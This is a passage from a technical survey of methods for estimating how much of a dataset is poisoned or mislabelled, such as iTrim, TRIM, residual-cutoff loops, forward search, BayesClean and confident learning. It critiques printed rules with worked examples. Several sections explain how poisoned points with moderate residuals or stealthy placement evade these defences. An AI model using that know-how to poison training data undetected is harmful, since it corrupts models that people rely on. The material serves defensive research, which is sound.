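The kink is clearly at 4%. With the recommended threshold of 0.001, however, the rule as printed selects 6%, because the curve first flattens between 4% and 6% and the rule returns the higher rate. *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (Müller, 2022), a dissertation that includes the same work, repeats the rule unchanged. Anyone implementing it from the text may want to return the previous candidate instead. The mistake loses only 19 clean points here, but the loss grows with the distance between candidates.

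### How well iTrim did in tests

Müller and colleagues first measured how much TRIM's results depend on the assumed rate. They added poisoned points at a rate of 4% to data on warfarin doses, loans and house prices, then ran TRIM with assumed rates of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The error on separate test data was lowest at an assumed rate of 4% and rose on both sides. On the warfarin data, the training loss fell almost to zero at 4% and hardly changed after that, so the loss curve levelled off at the same rate that gave the lowest test error.

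They then tested iTrim on 26 datasets with seven kinds of regression model and six poisoning rates from 0% to 10%, for a total of 1,092 combinations. They set the maximum rate to 14% and used six runs. They compared iTrim with TRIM at a fixed rate of 14%, reasoning that a defender who has to guess would rather guess too high. iTrim had lower errors in almost all cases. Its advantage was largest when the true rate was far below 14% and shrank as the rate rose.

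Comparing iTrim with a fixed rate of 14% is a weak test when the true rate never exceeds 10%. A fixed rate of 5% would have been a harder test of whether the search is worthwhile. The results also show prediction errors rather than the rates that iTrim selected, so they are better evidence that iTrim works as a defence than that it estimates the rate accurately.

In the warfarin case, with 2% of the points poisoned, iTrim removed nearly all the damage. The table gives the mean absolute error in the predicted dose.

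| Model | Clean data | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

The number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose, which had fallen by a median of 21%, returned to its original level. Support vector regression recovered least, with 2.9% fewer acceptable doses than on clean data. Huber regression, which gives large residuals less weight, hardly needed the defence. However, its threshold for a large residual is also hard to tune on poisoned data, according to Müller's dissertation.

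If this test used the same six candidate rates (0%, 2.8%, 5.6% and so on), the rule as printed would probably have selected 5.6%, almost three times the true rate. In that case, the good results would show that moderate over-trimming does little harm to these models, not that iTrim found the right rate.

The attack in all these tests also suits the method. It changes only the value to be predicted, moving it to whichever end of its permitted range is farther away. Müller and colleagues scale that range to run from 0 to 1, so each poisoned value moves by at least 0.5. Such points have very large residuals, which produce a sharp kink.

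### Poisoned points that leave no kink

When TRIM removes a few more points, the loss falls by roughly the share removed multiplied by their squared residual. A threshold on the fall is therefore a threshold on the residual in disguise. In the example with 1,040 points, if the poisoned points have a squared residual of s, the first step of 2% lowers the loss by

$$\frac{3+40s}{1040} - \frac{3+20s}{1020} \approx 0.0189\,s - 0.00006$$

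This is less than 0.001 when s is below 0.056, that is, when the residual is below about 0.24. The rule then stops at 2% and leaves half of the poisoned points in the data. A residual of 0.24 is more than four times the typical clean residual of 0.055, and nearly a quarter of the range. If recorded warfarin doses ran from 0 to 100 mg a week, the rule would miss poisoned records that were wrong by 20 mg, which is two-thirds of the 30 mg median dose that Jagielski and colleagues report.

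Missing such points may not matter if they are spread evenly over the data. Forty values that are all 0.2 too high would raise the mean of all 1,040 records by less than 0.008. But suppose all forty describe one type of patient with only 60 clean records. A flexible model would then predict doses for this group that are 0.08 too high, which is more than the typical clean residual.

Poisoned points with a wide range of residuals also blur the kink, because the loss flattens gradually as TRIM removes points from the largest residual down. A kink can appear even without poisoning. Forty patients who really need very different doses because of a rare condition not included in the model's inputs would produce the same curve as forty poisoned records.

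### Settings that matter more than they seem

Under the printed rule, the maximum rate and the number of runs can both change the result substantially, because together they set the distance between candidate rates. This contradicts Müller and colleagues, who say that the maximum can be arbitrarily large without affecting the result and that the number of runs has little influence. Six runs up to 14% give steps of 2.8 percentage points. In the example, where the correct rate is 4%, the rule would then choose 8.4% and discard 41 clean points as well as the 40 poisoned ones. With six runs up to 50%, it would choose 20% and discard 133 clean points.

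Very small steps are worse. A step of 0.1 percentage points removes only one or two data points, and removing even a point with a squared residual of 0.5 lowers the loss by less than 0.001. The rule therefore stops at once and leaves at least 38 of the 40 poisoned points in place. A user who adds runs to get a more precise estimate may get a much worse one.

As printed, the rule is also sensitive to its threshold. Müller and colleagues report that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 perform comparably, and they chose 0.001 after looking at the same 26 datasets they used for the evaluation. If targets and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, no squared residual can exceed 1, so removing another 2.8% of the points can lower the mean loss by at most about 0.028. With a threshold of 0.05, the printed rule would therefore always stop at the first step. With 0.0001, it would find no flat step in the example,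 because even trimming clean points lowers the loss by more than that. The experiments may have applied the threshold differently, perhaps to a rescaled loss.

The printed rule also handles clean data badly. Müller and colleagues say that a good defence should not spoil an unpoisoned dataset, but the rule can't return zero, because it compares each candidate with the one before it and zero has none before it. The lowest rate it can return is 2.8%, which discards 27 of 1,000 clean points. If the data are noisy, it may return no rate at all. With bell-shaped residuals and a mean squared residual of 0.03, every step up to 14% lowers the loss by more than 0.001, so no candidate qualifies. Noise on that scale is realistic, since Müller and colleagues mention a neural network with a mean squared error of 0.051 before any poisoning.

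Most of these problems are easy to fix. The user can divide each fall by the size of the step to get a slope, which depends much less on the number of runs. They can then set the threshold by deciding how large a residual must be to count as suspicious, given the ordinary noise in the data. They can also allow zero as an answer, and plot the whole curve instead of relying on the first flat step.

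The plot can also show when TRIM has missed the best possible fit. If TRIM always found that fit, the training loss could never rise as the assumed rate increased. A rise means that at least one run got stuck and needs a new random start. It is more dangerous when two neighbouring runs get stuck in the same way, because their losses are then nearly equal and the rule wrongly identifies this as the flat part of the curve.

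### Why ordinary cross-validation fails

Machine learning practitioners usually choose a setting by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, train on the rest with several values of the setting, and keep the value whose model best predicts the held-back part. Müller and colleagues reject this because the held-back part is poisoned too, so the method favors models that predict the poison.

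The earlier trimming example has 900 clean numbers centred on 0 and 100 corrupt ones equal to 5. The model predicts a single value, the mean of the numbers left after trimming. The table gives its expected squared error on held-back data with the same corruption and on clean data.

| Share trimmed before fitting | Prediction | Error on corrupted held-back data | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
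| 0% | 0.50 | 3.15 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 3.21 | 1.07 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 |

Cross-validation ranks the three choices in exactly the wrong order, with no trimming first. Trimming the held-back data at the same rate does not help, because the error then falls with every further point removed, so the highest rate scores best. Scoring each model by its median error is more promising, since a minority of bad records cannot move the median far. The median absolute error on the corrupted data is about 0.86 for a prediction of 0.50 and 0.77 for a prediction of 0, so the prediction of 0 is correctly ranked as better.

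When labels are flipped at random, by contrast, the formula behind Angluin and Laird's procedure implies that a classifier's error rate on held-back noisy labels rises steadily with its true error rate. Ranking classifiers by their error on these labels therefore gives the correct order, even though every classifier looks worse than it is.

A clean validation set also solves the problem for poisoned data. In the example, a trusted sample of about 230 records would be enough to put errors of 1.07 and 1.00 two standard errors apart. Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues use a validation set this way in *Closing the BIG-LID*. They criticise TRIM for needing to know the number of clean records. Their own method instead builds a list of suspect records over many rounds. In each round, it finds the training records that most influence the validation error, adds to the list any of them that lie at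 unusual distances from their neighbours, and refits the model with less weight on every suspect.

The number of rounds now serves as the assumed rate. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that their method added most of the poisoned records to the list in the early rounds but kept adding clean ones at a steady pace, so running it for too long does harm. It therefore returns the model from the round with the lowest validation error. With 6% of the training data poisoned, the error on two of their three datasets rose by less than 5%. The attacker in these experiments adds points only to the training set, so the method still depends on unpoisoned validation data.

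### Later variants

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, tackle the dead ends in TRIM with a method called Proda. It draws many small random groups of γ points and fits a model to each. For each model, it takes the points that lie closest, as many as there should be clean ones, and refits. It then keeps the set with the lowest error. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, a group is entirely clean with probability (1−ε)^γ, so the number of groups needed for a chance δ of never drawing a clean one is

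$$\frac{\log \delta}{\log\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{\gamma}\bigr)}$$

Proda does not search for the rate. When it is unknown, Wen and colleagues assume 20%, because attackers can rarely control more, and they argue that assuming too high a rate mainly makes the method slower. It can take far longer. With groups of 50 points, a size they use in their experiments, and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives 83 groups for a rate of 4% and about 807,000 for a rate of 20%. With groups of 10, a rate of 20% requires only 102 groups, but small groups give less reliable fits. Assuming 20% also means discarding 208 of the 1,040 points in the earlier example, at least 168 of which are clean.

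Wen and colleagues present Proda as faster than TRIM, which they say takes exponential time in the worst case. They base this on the number of possible subsets, which is only an upper limit on the number of rounds. Jagielski and colleagues observed a few dozen rounds, so TRIM with a hundred random starts would usually need much less computation than Proda with hundreds of thousands of groups.

Müller's dissertation describes a method for classification that needs no list of candidate rates. It trains a classifier on all the data and records the probability the classifier gives to each example's label. It then sorts the examples by this probability, finds where the sorted values rise most steeply, and removes every example below that point. It retrains on the rest, scores the whole original dataset again, and repeats the process until the selection stops changing. The share removed is the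 estimated rate. Müller tested the method with up to 10% of the data poisoned. Like iTrim, it relies on a visible gap between bad and good examples. It also has no natural way to return zero, because the sorted values have a steepest point even when every label is right.

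## Resetting the cutoff after every fit

Some methods use a cutoff on the residuals instead of candidate rates. The user chooses a number k, fits a model, computes the standard deviation of the residuals, rejects every point more than k standard deviations from the fit, and refits the model to the rest. The user then computes a new standard deviation and cutoff from the remaining points, and repeats the process until the selection stops changing. The share rejected at the end is the estimated rate. On clean data, this estimate depends only on k.

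*A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (Jiao, 2026) cites seven economics papers that use a version of this method, with a cutoff such as 1.96 standard deviations. Most applied studies stop after one round, but Jiao recommends continuing until the result settles.

### How the loop discards clean data

Suppose that the residuals are clean and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the current cutoff is c. The points that survive follow a bell curve without its tails, so their standard deviation is less than 1. Write φ(c) for the height of the curve at c and ψ(c) for the share of points between −c and c. Integrating by parts gives the variance of the surviving points, a formula that also appears in Johansen and Nielsen's *Analysis of the Forward Search using some new results for martingales* (2016):

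$$\varsigma^2(c) = \frac{1}{\psi(c)}\int_{-c}^{c} z^2\varphi(z)\,dz = 1 - \frac{2c\,\varphi(c)}{\psi(c)}$$

The next cutoff is kς(c). The loop therefore settles where c = kς(c), or

$$\frac{c}{\varsigma(c)} = k$$

The ratio on the left approaches √3, or about 1.73, as c shrinks to zero, and it rises as c grows. The limit is √3 because a bell curve is nearly flat over a very narrow range, and a flat distribution between −c and c has a standard deviation of c/√3. If k is above √3, the loop can settle at exactly one positive cutoff. If k is below √3, every new cutoff is smaller than the last, and the loop ends up rejecting everything.

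| Cutoff k | Clean data rejected in the first round | Clean data rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 14.7% |
| 1.96 | 5.0% | 17.8% |
| 1.5 | 13.4% | 100% |

On clean data with k = 2, the share rejected is 4.6%, 7.9%, 10.0%, 11.5% and 12.4% in the first five rounds, and it levels off at 14.7%. A user with 1,000 clean records would conclude that 147 of them were corrupt. These figures are for unlimited data. With a finite dataset and k = 1.5, the loop would usually stop with only a small fraction of the data left.

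### Two ways to stop the shrinkage

Jiao's version of the loop includes a consistency correction, which divides the variance of the surviving points by ς²(k). For k = 2, if the current estimate of the noise is right, the surviving points have 0.774 times the true variance, and dividing by ς²(2) = 0.774 restores it. The loop then settles at a cutoff of two true standard deviations and rejects 4.6% of clean data instead of 14.7%. For ordinary regression on clean, bell-shaped data, Jiao's formulas imply that about 23% of an error in the coefficients and 47% of an error in the noise scale remain after each round at this cutoff. The correction also works for k below √3.

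The corrected loop still rejects some clean data, so the share rejected is not yet an estimate of the contamination rate. If R is the share rejected, γ is the share of clean points that lie beyond the cutoff, and every corrupt point lies beyond it too, then

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{R-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The loop also affects standard errors. By Jiao's formulas, if the data are clean and a user runs the corrected loop at 1.96, the usual standard errors from the final fit will be about 24% too small, which makes weak effects look significant. Jiao reanalysed a 2019 study by Acemoglu and others, which found that democracy had a positive effect on economic growth and used a 1.96 cutoff to check for outliers. With adjusted standard errors, the trimmed estimate was no longer significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

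The other repair is to measure the spread in a way that the tails hardly affect. The usual choice is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median size of the residuals, divided by 0.6745 so that it equals the standard deviation for a bell curve. Computing it from all the residuals, including those of rejected points, prevents earlier rejections from shrinking it. If it were computed only from the surviving points, a loop with k = 2 would still reject 6.4% of clean data.

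The choice of k still matters with this measure. *SHIFT* (2026) refits a model of how an outcome depends on a dose after rejecting points beyond k times the MAD. In one simulated test, its error was 0.177 at k = 2, 0.249 at k = 3 and 0.483 at k = 5. The paper describes its default of k = 3 as within 25% of the best choice, but on these figures the error is 41% higher than at k = 2.

### Masking and swamping

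Corrupt points inflate the standard deviation, which widens the cutoff meant to exclude them. Statisticians call this masking. The earlier example of 900 clean numbers centred on 0 and 100 corrupt ones equal to 5 has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 1.77. With k = 3, the upper cutoff is 5.82, so the loop rejects nothing and estimates a rate of 0%. With k = 2, it rejects all the corrupt values in the first round but then discards nearly 15% of the clean ones, so it estimates 23% when the true rate is 10%.

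At k = 3 it would make no difference if the corrupt values were a million instead of 5. When a share ε of the data all equal v, their distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,v}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,v^2}} < \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit on the right is 3 when ε is 10%, so a rule of three standard deviations can never reject a cluster of identical outliers that makes up 10% or more of the data. A rule of two standard deviations can never reject such a cluster if it makes up 20% or more.

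The consistency correction does not reduce masking, because it only increases the estimated spread. Using the MAD does reduce it. With the fit centred on zero, the MAD gives a spread of 1.13 in the example and a cutoff of 3.4 for k = 3, so the loop rejects the 100 corrupt values and perhaps one clean one. However, if more than about 32% of the values equalled 5, the cutoff would exceed 5 and the loop would keep all the corrupt values.

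Swamping is the opposite error, in which corrupt points pull the fit so far that clean points look like outliers. Suppose 100 clean points lie close to the line y = 0, with x following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 corrupt points sit at x = 10, y = 10. Least squares gives a line with slope 0.90 that passes within 0.9 of the corrupt points. The cutoff for k = 2 is 1.8, so the loop keeps all ten corrupt points and rejects about five clean ones. Without those clean points, the next line is steeper and passes within 0.7 of the corrupt points.

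A robust measure of spread cannot correct a bad initial fit. Jiao notes that a loop starting from a fit to the full sample is not very robust to points with extreme inputs, like the ten in this example. One alternative is to fit a model to each half of the data and use it to screen the other half, but this helps mainly when the corrupt points are concentrated in one half.

TRIM, which alternates between fitting and keeping a fixed number of the best-fitting points, can discard clean points and keep poisoned ones at the same time. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the poisoned points lie close to the clean ones. TRIM rejects several clean points and no poisoned ones, and the resulting line is further from the correct one than it would be with no defence.

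### Comparing the tails

A fixed cutoff always rejects some clean points, because a bell curve has no end. Gervini and Yohai (2002), in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, instead reject only as many points as there are in excess of what a bell curve would produce:

1. Fit the model by a robust method, such as least median of squares, which minimises the median squared residual instead of the sum.
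2. Divide the residuals by a robust measure of their spread, such as the MAD.
3. For every value t from 2.5 upwards, compute the share of residuals no larger than t in size, Fₙ(t), and subtract it from the share F(t) expected under a bell curve. The largest difference is the estimated share of outliers:

$$d_n = \sup_{t \ge 2.5}\,\{F(t) - F_n(t)\}^+$$

4. Reject the share dₙ of points with the largest residuals, and refit once by least squares.

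The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. In the running example, the difference is largest just below the corrupt values. 90% of the residuals fall below that point, compared with almost 100% under a bell curve. So dₙ is 10%, and the method rejects exactly the corrupt values.

With unlimited data, a bell-shaped clean distribution and the correct noise scale, dₙ cannot exceed the contamination rate. If Q(t) is the share of corrupt residuals no larger than t, the difference between the two curves is ε[F(t) − Q(t)], which is at most ε. However, dₙ may be much smaller than ε. In an earlier example, 30% of the data came from a bell curve three times as wide as the clean one, and the minimum contamination fraction was 20%. For the same data, dₙ would be about 12%, because the method uses only residuals beyond 2.5.

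As a clean sample grows, dₙ tends to zero, so the refit approaches ordinary least squares. Gervini and Yohai measured the method's efficiency on clean data by comparing its mean squared error with that of least squares. With 1,000 observations, two coefficients and a least median of squares starting fit, its efficiency was 93%, compared with 79% for a fixed cutoff of 2.5. With 20 observations, the efficiencies were 61% and 58%. On contaminated samples the two rules performed about equally well, and on four classic datasets with known outliers they removed the same points.

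*A robust approach for ROC curves with covariates* (2020) points out that dₙ can be large in small samples even without outliers. The method also needs a robust first fit, a noise scale and a reference distribution for the clean residuals. *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter* (2014) applies the rule to individual entries in a table. It proves that the share of clean entries flagged goes to zero as the sample grows if the reference distribution has tails at least as heavy as the true one. If the true tails are heavier, the method counts the difference as contamination. For example, clean residuals that follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom would give a dₙ of about 5% however large the sample.

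### Letting points in one at a time

The forward search starts with a small set of points that fit well and adds the others gradually. Johansen and Nielsen trace it to work by Hadi and Simonoff in the early 1990s, which Atkinson, Riani and Cerioli developed further. For regression it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the data by a robust method, and select the m points with the smallest residuals.
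2. Fit the model to those m points by least squares.
3. Compute the residuals of all n points from this fit. Divide the (m+1)th smallest by the standard deviation of the residuals in the selected set, and record the result, called the forward residual.
4. Select the m+1 points with the smallest residuals, and return to step 2 until the set includes everything.

Each round selects the set from scratch, so a point can leave after entering. The user plots the forward residuals against m and looks for a jump. In the running example, the forward residual is about 3.3 just before the last clean value enters and 5 just before the first corrupt value enters. The jump comes at 900 points, which puts the contamination rate at 10%. As the corrupt values enter, they inflate the standard deviation, and the forward residual falls to about 2.5 by the end. The fit to the full dataset would therefore look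 normal on its own, but the plot shows the masking as it develops.

To decide whether a jump is real, the user needs to know how the plot behaves on clean data. The forward residual follows the ratio c/ς(c) from the fixed-point calculation, so on clean, bell-shaped data the curve starts near √3 and rises. Johansen and Nielsen work out how much the curve varies around this path in large samples, which lets a user draw confidence bands for each point or for the whole curve. Bands for the whole curve are safer for a user who searches it for a jump.

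The forward search needs a robust starting fit, and the bands require a known, symmetric shape for the clean residuals, though not a known noise scale. Johansen and Nielsen's theory covers only clean data, so a user can use it to predict how often the search will raise a false alarm, but not how accurately it will estimate the corruption rate when outliers are present. Corrupt points that fit the model well may also enter early and never cause a jump.

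### Lowering the threshold step by step

Robots often have to cope with far more bad data than good. To locate an object, for example, a robot may match points from a laser scan to a model of the object, and most of the matches can be wrong. Antonante, Tzoumas and colleagues (2020), in *Outlier-Robust Estimation*, describe a method for such problems called adaptive trimming, or ADAPT:

1. Fit the model to all the measurements, and set the threshold at 99% of the largest residual.
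2. Keep every measurement with a residual below the threshold, including any that an earlier round rejected, and refit.
3. Stop if the error of the kept measurements is within a given noise bound and has hardly changed for three rounds.
4. Otherwise, set the threshold at 99% of the largest residual among the kept measurements, and return to step 2.

The noise bound takes the place of the contamination rate. If the bound applies to the total squared error, it can cause masking. Antonante and colleagues give the example of three measurements, 0, 0 and 4, where the true value is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Clean data would satisfy a bound of 11.35 on the total squared error 99% of the time. The mean of all three is 1.33, which gives a total squared error of 10.67, so keeping the outlier, 4, satisfies the bound.

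Users often don't know the noise scale, and it can change over time, for instance when a robot gets a flat tyre. Antonante and colleagues therefore developed two "minimally tuned" methods. One of them, ADAPT-MinT, replaces the noise bound with another stopping rule. In each round it divides the residuals into a low group and a high group, and it stops when the distance between the groups' centres settles. Users must still set how steady the distance has to be, but the same value worked in all three of the paper's applications.

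GNC-MinT uses a cutoff on individual residuals and lowers it in stages. For each cutoff, it first solves a smoothed version of the problem and then gradually restores the sharp cutoff. This technique, called graduated non-convexity, reduces the risk of settling on a bad fit. The method then tests how closely the squared residuals of the kept points follow the distribution that normal noise would produce, and sets the next cutoff halfway between the current one and the largest kept residual. It returns the fit with the best test score. The test guards against the shrinkage that ruins the simple loop, because a cutoff that removes the tails of the clean data makes the residuals look less normal. The user has to supply upper and lower bounds for the cutoff and assume that the noise is normal.

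The minimally tuned methods, ADAPT-MinT and GNC-MinT, both tolerated 80% outliers when aligning a scan or an image with a known shape, as did the versions given the noise scale. When reconstructing a robot's path in two dimensions, ADAPT-MinT tolerated 60% and GNC-MinT 80%, while graduated non-convexity with a known noise scale tolerated 90%. In three dimensions, both minimally tuned methods tolerated 90%, but ADAPT-MinT took about an hour and GNC-MinT under two minutes.

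These figures measure how well the methods recover the right fit, not how accurately they estimate the rate. ADAPT and ADAPT-MinT can never return a rate of zero, because their threshold always lies below the largest residual among the kept points. They also shouldn't be expected to tolerate 80% poisoning, because an attacker can make poisoned records agree with one another, whereas wrong matches in a scan usually conflict. Antonante and colleagues prove that, under an unproved but widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no reasonably fast algorithm can even approximately identify the outliers in the worst case. This remains true if the algorithm knows how many there are and the clean data contain no noise.

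### Rejecting by predictive variance

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed a defence called BayesClean for attacks that place poisoned points where they raise the model's error without standing out from the clean data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted value μ and a predictive variance

$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat\beta^{-1} + x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,x$$

The first term is the noise variance estimated from the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the coefficients (Σ) at the record's inputs x. BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 predictive standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects those farther out. In the experiments it rejected the flagged records too, so the effective cutoff was 0.5. The same cutoffs applied to every dataset and poisoning rate.

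The share of points that BayesClean rejects does not indicate the contamination rate. If clean residuals follow a bell curve, its cutoff of 0.5 standard deviations from the prediction would reject 62% of clean points. Poisoned points that disagree with the clean data raise the estimated noise and widen the interval. This would normally cause masking, but the very low cutoff probably compensates.

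The rule as printed also differs from its description in the text. It accepts a record if |y| is at most |μ + 0.5σ\*|, which gives an interval centred on zero instead of μ. With a prediction of 2 and a predictive standard deviation of 1, it would accept a recorded value of −2 and reject 2.6. The experiments may have used the interval described in the text, so anyone implementing the method should check which version they have.

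Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested BayesClean on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use, with between 253 and 9,868 training records and poisoning rates from 0% to 45%. They measured each defence by how much it reduced the test error compared with no defence. TRIM, Proda and a gradient-based filter called SEVER mostly worked well at low poisoning rates but worse at high ones. BayesClean was competitive at low rates when the attack was aggressive, and outperformed most of the others once more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, even when the attack was stealthy. DUTI, which uses a trusted sample, also did well except on the house prices. When the attack put almost all the weight on stealth, most existing defences made the test error higher than it was with no defence.

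Part of BayesClean's advantage in this comparison may come from the wrong rate given to the defences that need one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set those defences to reject 40% of the data regardless of how much was poisoned. When the true rate was 20%, they had to discard at least a quarter of the clean records.

In a separate test on synthetic data, TRIM received the exact number of poisoned points. The clean points followed the line y = 0.8x, with x between −5 and 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. TRIM still failed to remove some of the poisoned points above a poisoning rate of about 24%, while BayesClean filtered them out at 30%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think the poisoned points had pulled the fitted line so far towards themselves that clean points had errors as large or larger, which would lead TRIM to discard clean points in their place.

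The 24% threshold comes from one arrangement of points and will differ for others. The test also does not show whether TRIM got stuck on a poor subset or whether the subset with the lowest error contained poisoned points. In the second case, more random starts would not help.

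## Estimating the rate from a fitted mixture or likelihood

A mixture model treats a dataset as a mix of clean and corrupt parts, and the fitted share of the corrupt part is the estimated rate. This method doesn't require a trusted sample or a cutoff on the residuals, but the user has to make assumptions about how the data in each part are distributed. If those assumptions are wrong, more data will not correct the estimate.

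### Groups of anomaly scores

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, assume that the data fall into groups, each of them wholly normal or wholly anomalous. Their method is called γGMM, where γ is their symbol for the contamination rate:

1. Score every record with several anomaly detectors. Take logarithms of the scores and put them on a common scale. With ten detectors, each record becomes a point with ten coordinates, and higher values are more suspicious.
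2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to these points. The fitting procedure chooses the number of groups.
3. Rank the groups from most to least anomalous. A group ranks high if its scores are high on average and vary little. Then give each group a probability of being anomalous, assuming that every group above it is. This probability is an S-shaped function of the group's rank score.
4. Multiply these probabilities to get the chance that exactly the first k groups are anomalous, for every k. The rate is then the combined size of those k groups, so the result is a whole distribution of possible rates.

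The user sets the S-shaped function's two parameters by estimating the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that at least 15% of the data are anomalous. Both probabilities default to 1%. Perini and colleagues also cap the rate at 25%, on the grounds that anomalies must be rare.

Suppose the fitted groups make up 2%, 3%, 12% and 83% of the data, and their rank scores are evenly spaced. If we ignore uncertainty about the sizes, γGMM gives the following probabilities.

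| Anomalous groups | Rate | Default answers | Second answer changed to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| First | 2% | 42% | 21% |
| First two | 5% | 56% | 68% |
| First three | 17% | 1% | 10% |
| **Average rate** | | **3.8%** | **5.5%** |

The method picks the S-shaped function so that the final probabilities match the answers, so strong evidence cannot overturn them as it could an ordinary prior. With the default answers, the method gives a 99% chance of at least some anomalies even if the data are clean. It also gives a 1% chance that the rate is 15% or more, no matter how anomalous the third group looks. A user who suspects heavy contamination has to say so in the second answer.

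Perini and colleagues tested the method on 20 benchmark datasets and two sets of wind-turbine readings, in which the anomalies were periods of ice on the blades. Its average error was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for the best two of 21 rules that set a cutoff on the scores. That is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but the error is too large for the method to be useful on nearly clean data.

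The stated uncertainty was also about right. Intervals meant to contain the true rate half the time did so in roughly half the datasets, and the mismatch never exceeded 10 percentage points at any level. This is a loose check, because with 22 datasets even a perfectly calibrated method would typically miss by about 11 points at the 50% level. Calibration got worse with three detectors but stayed fairly good with five.

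Perini and colleagues also varied the two answers between 0.01% and 10%, and describe the results as similar to the default's. But the average errors they report for these runs, 0.252 to 0.32, are about ten times the default's 0.026, so the decimal points are probably misplaced. In a quarter of cases, a detector performed better with its threshold set from the estimated rate than from the true rate, because it had ranked some normal records above anomalous ones.

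In poisoned data, a group may well contain both clean and corrupt examples. Li, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, allow for this by removing individual examples. They fit a separate mixture to each class and look for examples that fit another class better than their own. The defence moves such examples, and revises or deletes the group they came from, if this lowers the Bayesian information criterion:

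$$\text{BIC} = \tfrac12 \log N \times (\text{number of parameters}) - \text{log-likelihood}$$

With 1,000 examples, the penalty is 3.45 per parameter. Deleting a two-dimensional bell curve, which has six parameters, lowers the total penalty by 20.7, so it is worthwhile if the log-likelihood falls by less than that. The share of examples that the defence removes can serve as an estimate of the corruption rate, and this estimate can be zero.

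The method suits flipped labels, because a flipped example usually resembles the class it came from. It works less well when classes overlap. If two classes follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, 16% of correctly labelled examples fit the other class better. Moving them to that class raises the likelihood, so the defence could remove many of them as poison.

### Counting confident disagreements

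When the corruption consists of wrong class labels, a classifier can do the work of the mixture. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, count the examples on which a classifier confidently disagrees with the recorded label. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A leopard may be more likely to end up labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard runs the same risk. The procedure is:

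1. Train the classifier by cross-validation, so that each example's predicted probabilities come from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class j, compute a threshold tⱼ, the average probability of class j among the examples labelled j.
3. Count an example as truly belonging to class j if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If it passes the threshold for several classes, choose the most probable one.
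4. Scale the counts to match the number of examples with each recorded label. The share of examples whose counted class differs from their label is the estimated rate.

If 10% of 500 cats are labeled "dog" and 20% of 500 dogs are labeled "cat", the true rate of wrong labels is 15%. An ideal classifier would give every cat a 0.9 probability of the label "cat" and every dog a 0.8 probability of the label "dog". The thresholds are 0.77 for cats and 0.72 for dogs, so every animal passes only the threshold for its true class, and the count includes all 150 wrong labels.

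The probabilities don't have to be perfectly calibrated. If the classifier pulled all of them halfway towards 0.5, the thresholds would move with them and the counts would stay the same. Separate thresholds for each class also help when a classifier is more confident about one class than another. The method fails if the classifier has memorised its labels, because each example would then have a probability near 1 for its recorded label, right or wrong, and the estimated rate would be zero. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that the original method uses four-fold cross-validation for this reason.

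Cross-validation does not help when labelling mistakes follow a pattern. If annotators label nearly every husky "wolf", the classifier will learn to do the same, and the method will miss these errors. The method can also count a correct label as wrong if the classifier confidently misclassifies an unusual image. Uncertain predictions do much less harm. Suppose that all the labels are right, and that the classifier gives 400 of the 500 cats a 0.95 probability of being cats and the other 100 a probability of 0.6, and likewise for the dogs. The threshold is 0.88 for both classes. The images with uncertain predictions pass neither threshold, so the estimated rate is correctly zero.

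Some of the labels the method counts are errors only under a broad definition. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 645 images of missiles carry the label "projectile". These labels are imprecise but not false, since a missile is a projectile. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats the examples that confident learning flags only as candidates for human review.

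### Estimating a flip rate from the likelihoods

Preference data have no fixed classes, but a trained model assigns a probability to each recorded choice. Robust DPO needs the user to supply a flip rate, whereas Fujisawa and colleagues estimate one from these probabilities. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each pair's influence on training by σ^γ, where σ is the probability, or likelihood, that the model gives to the recorded choice, and γ is here a tuning setting with a default of 2. At the default, a pair with a likelihood of 0.1 keeps only 1% of its influence.

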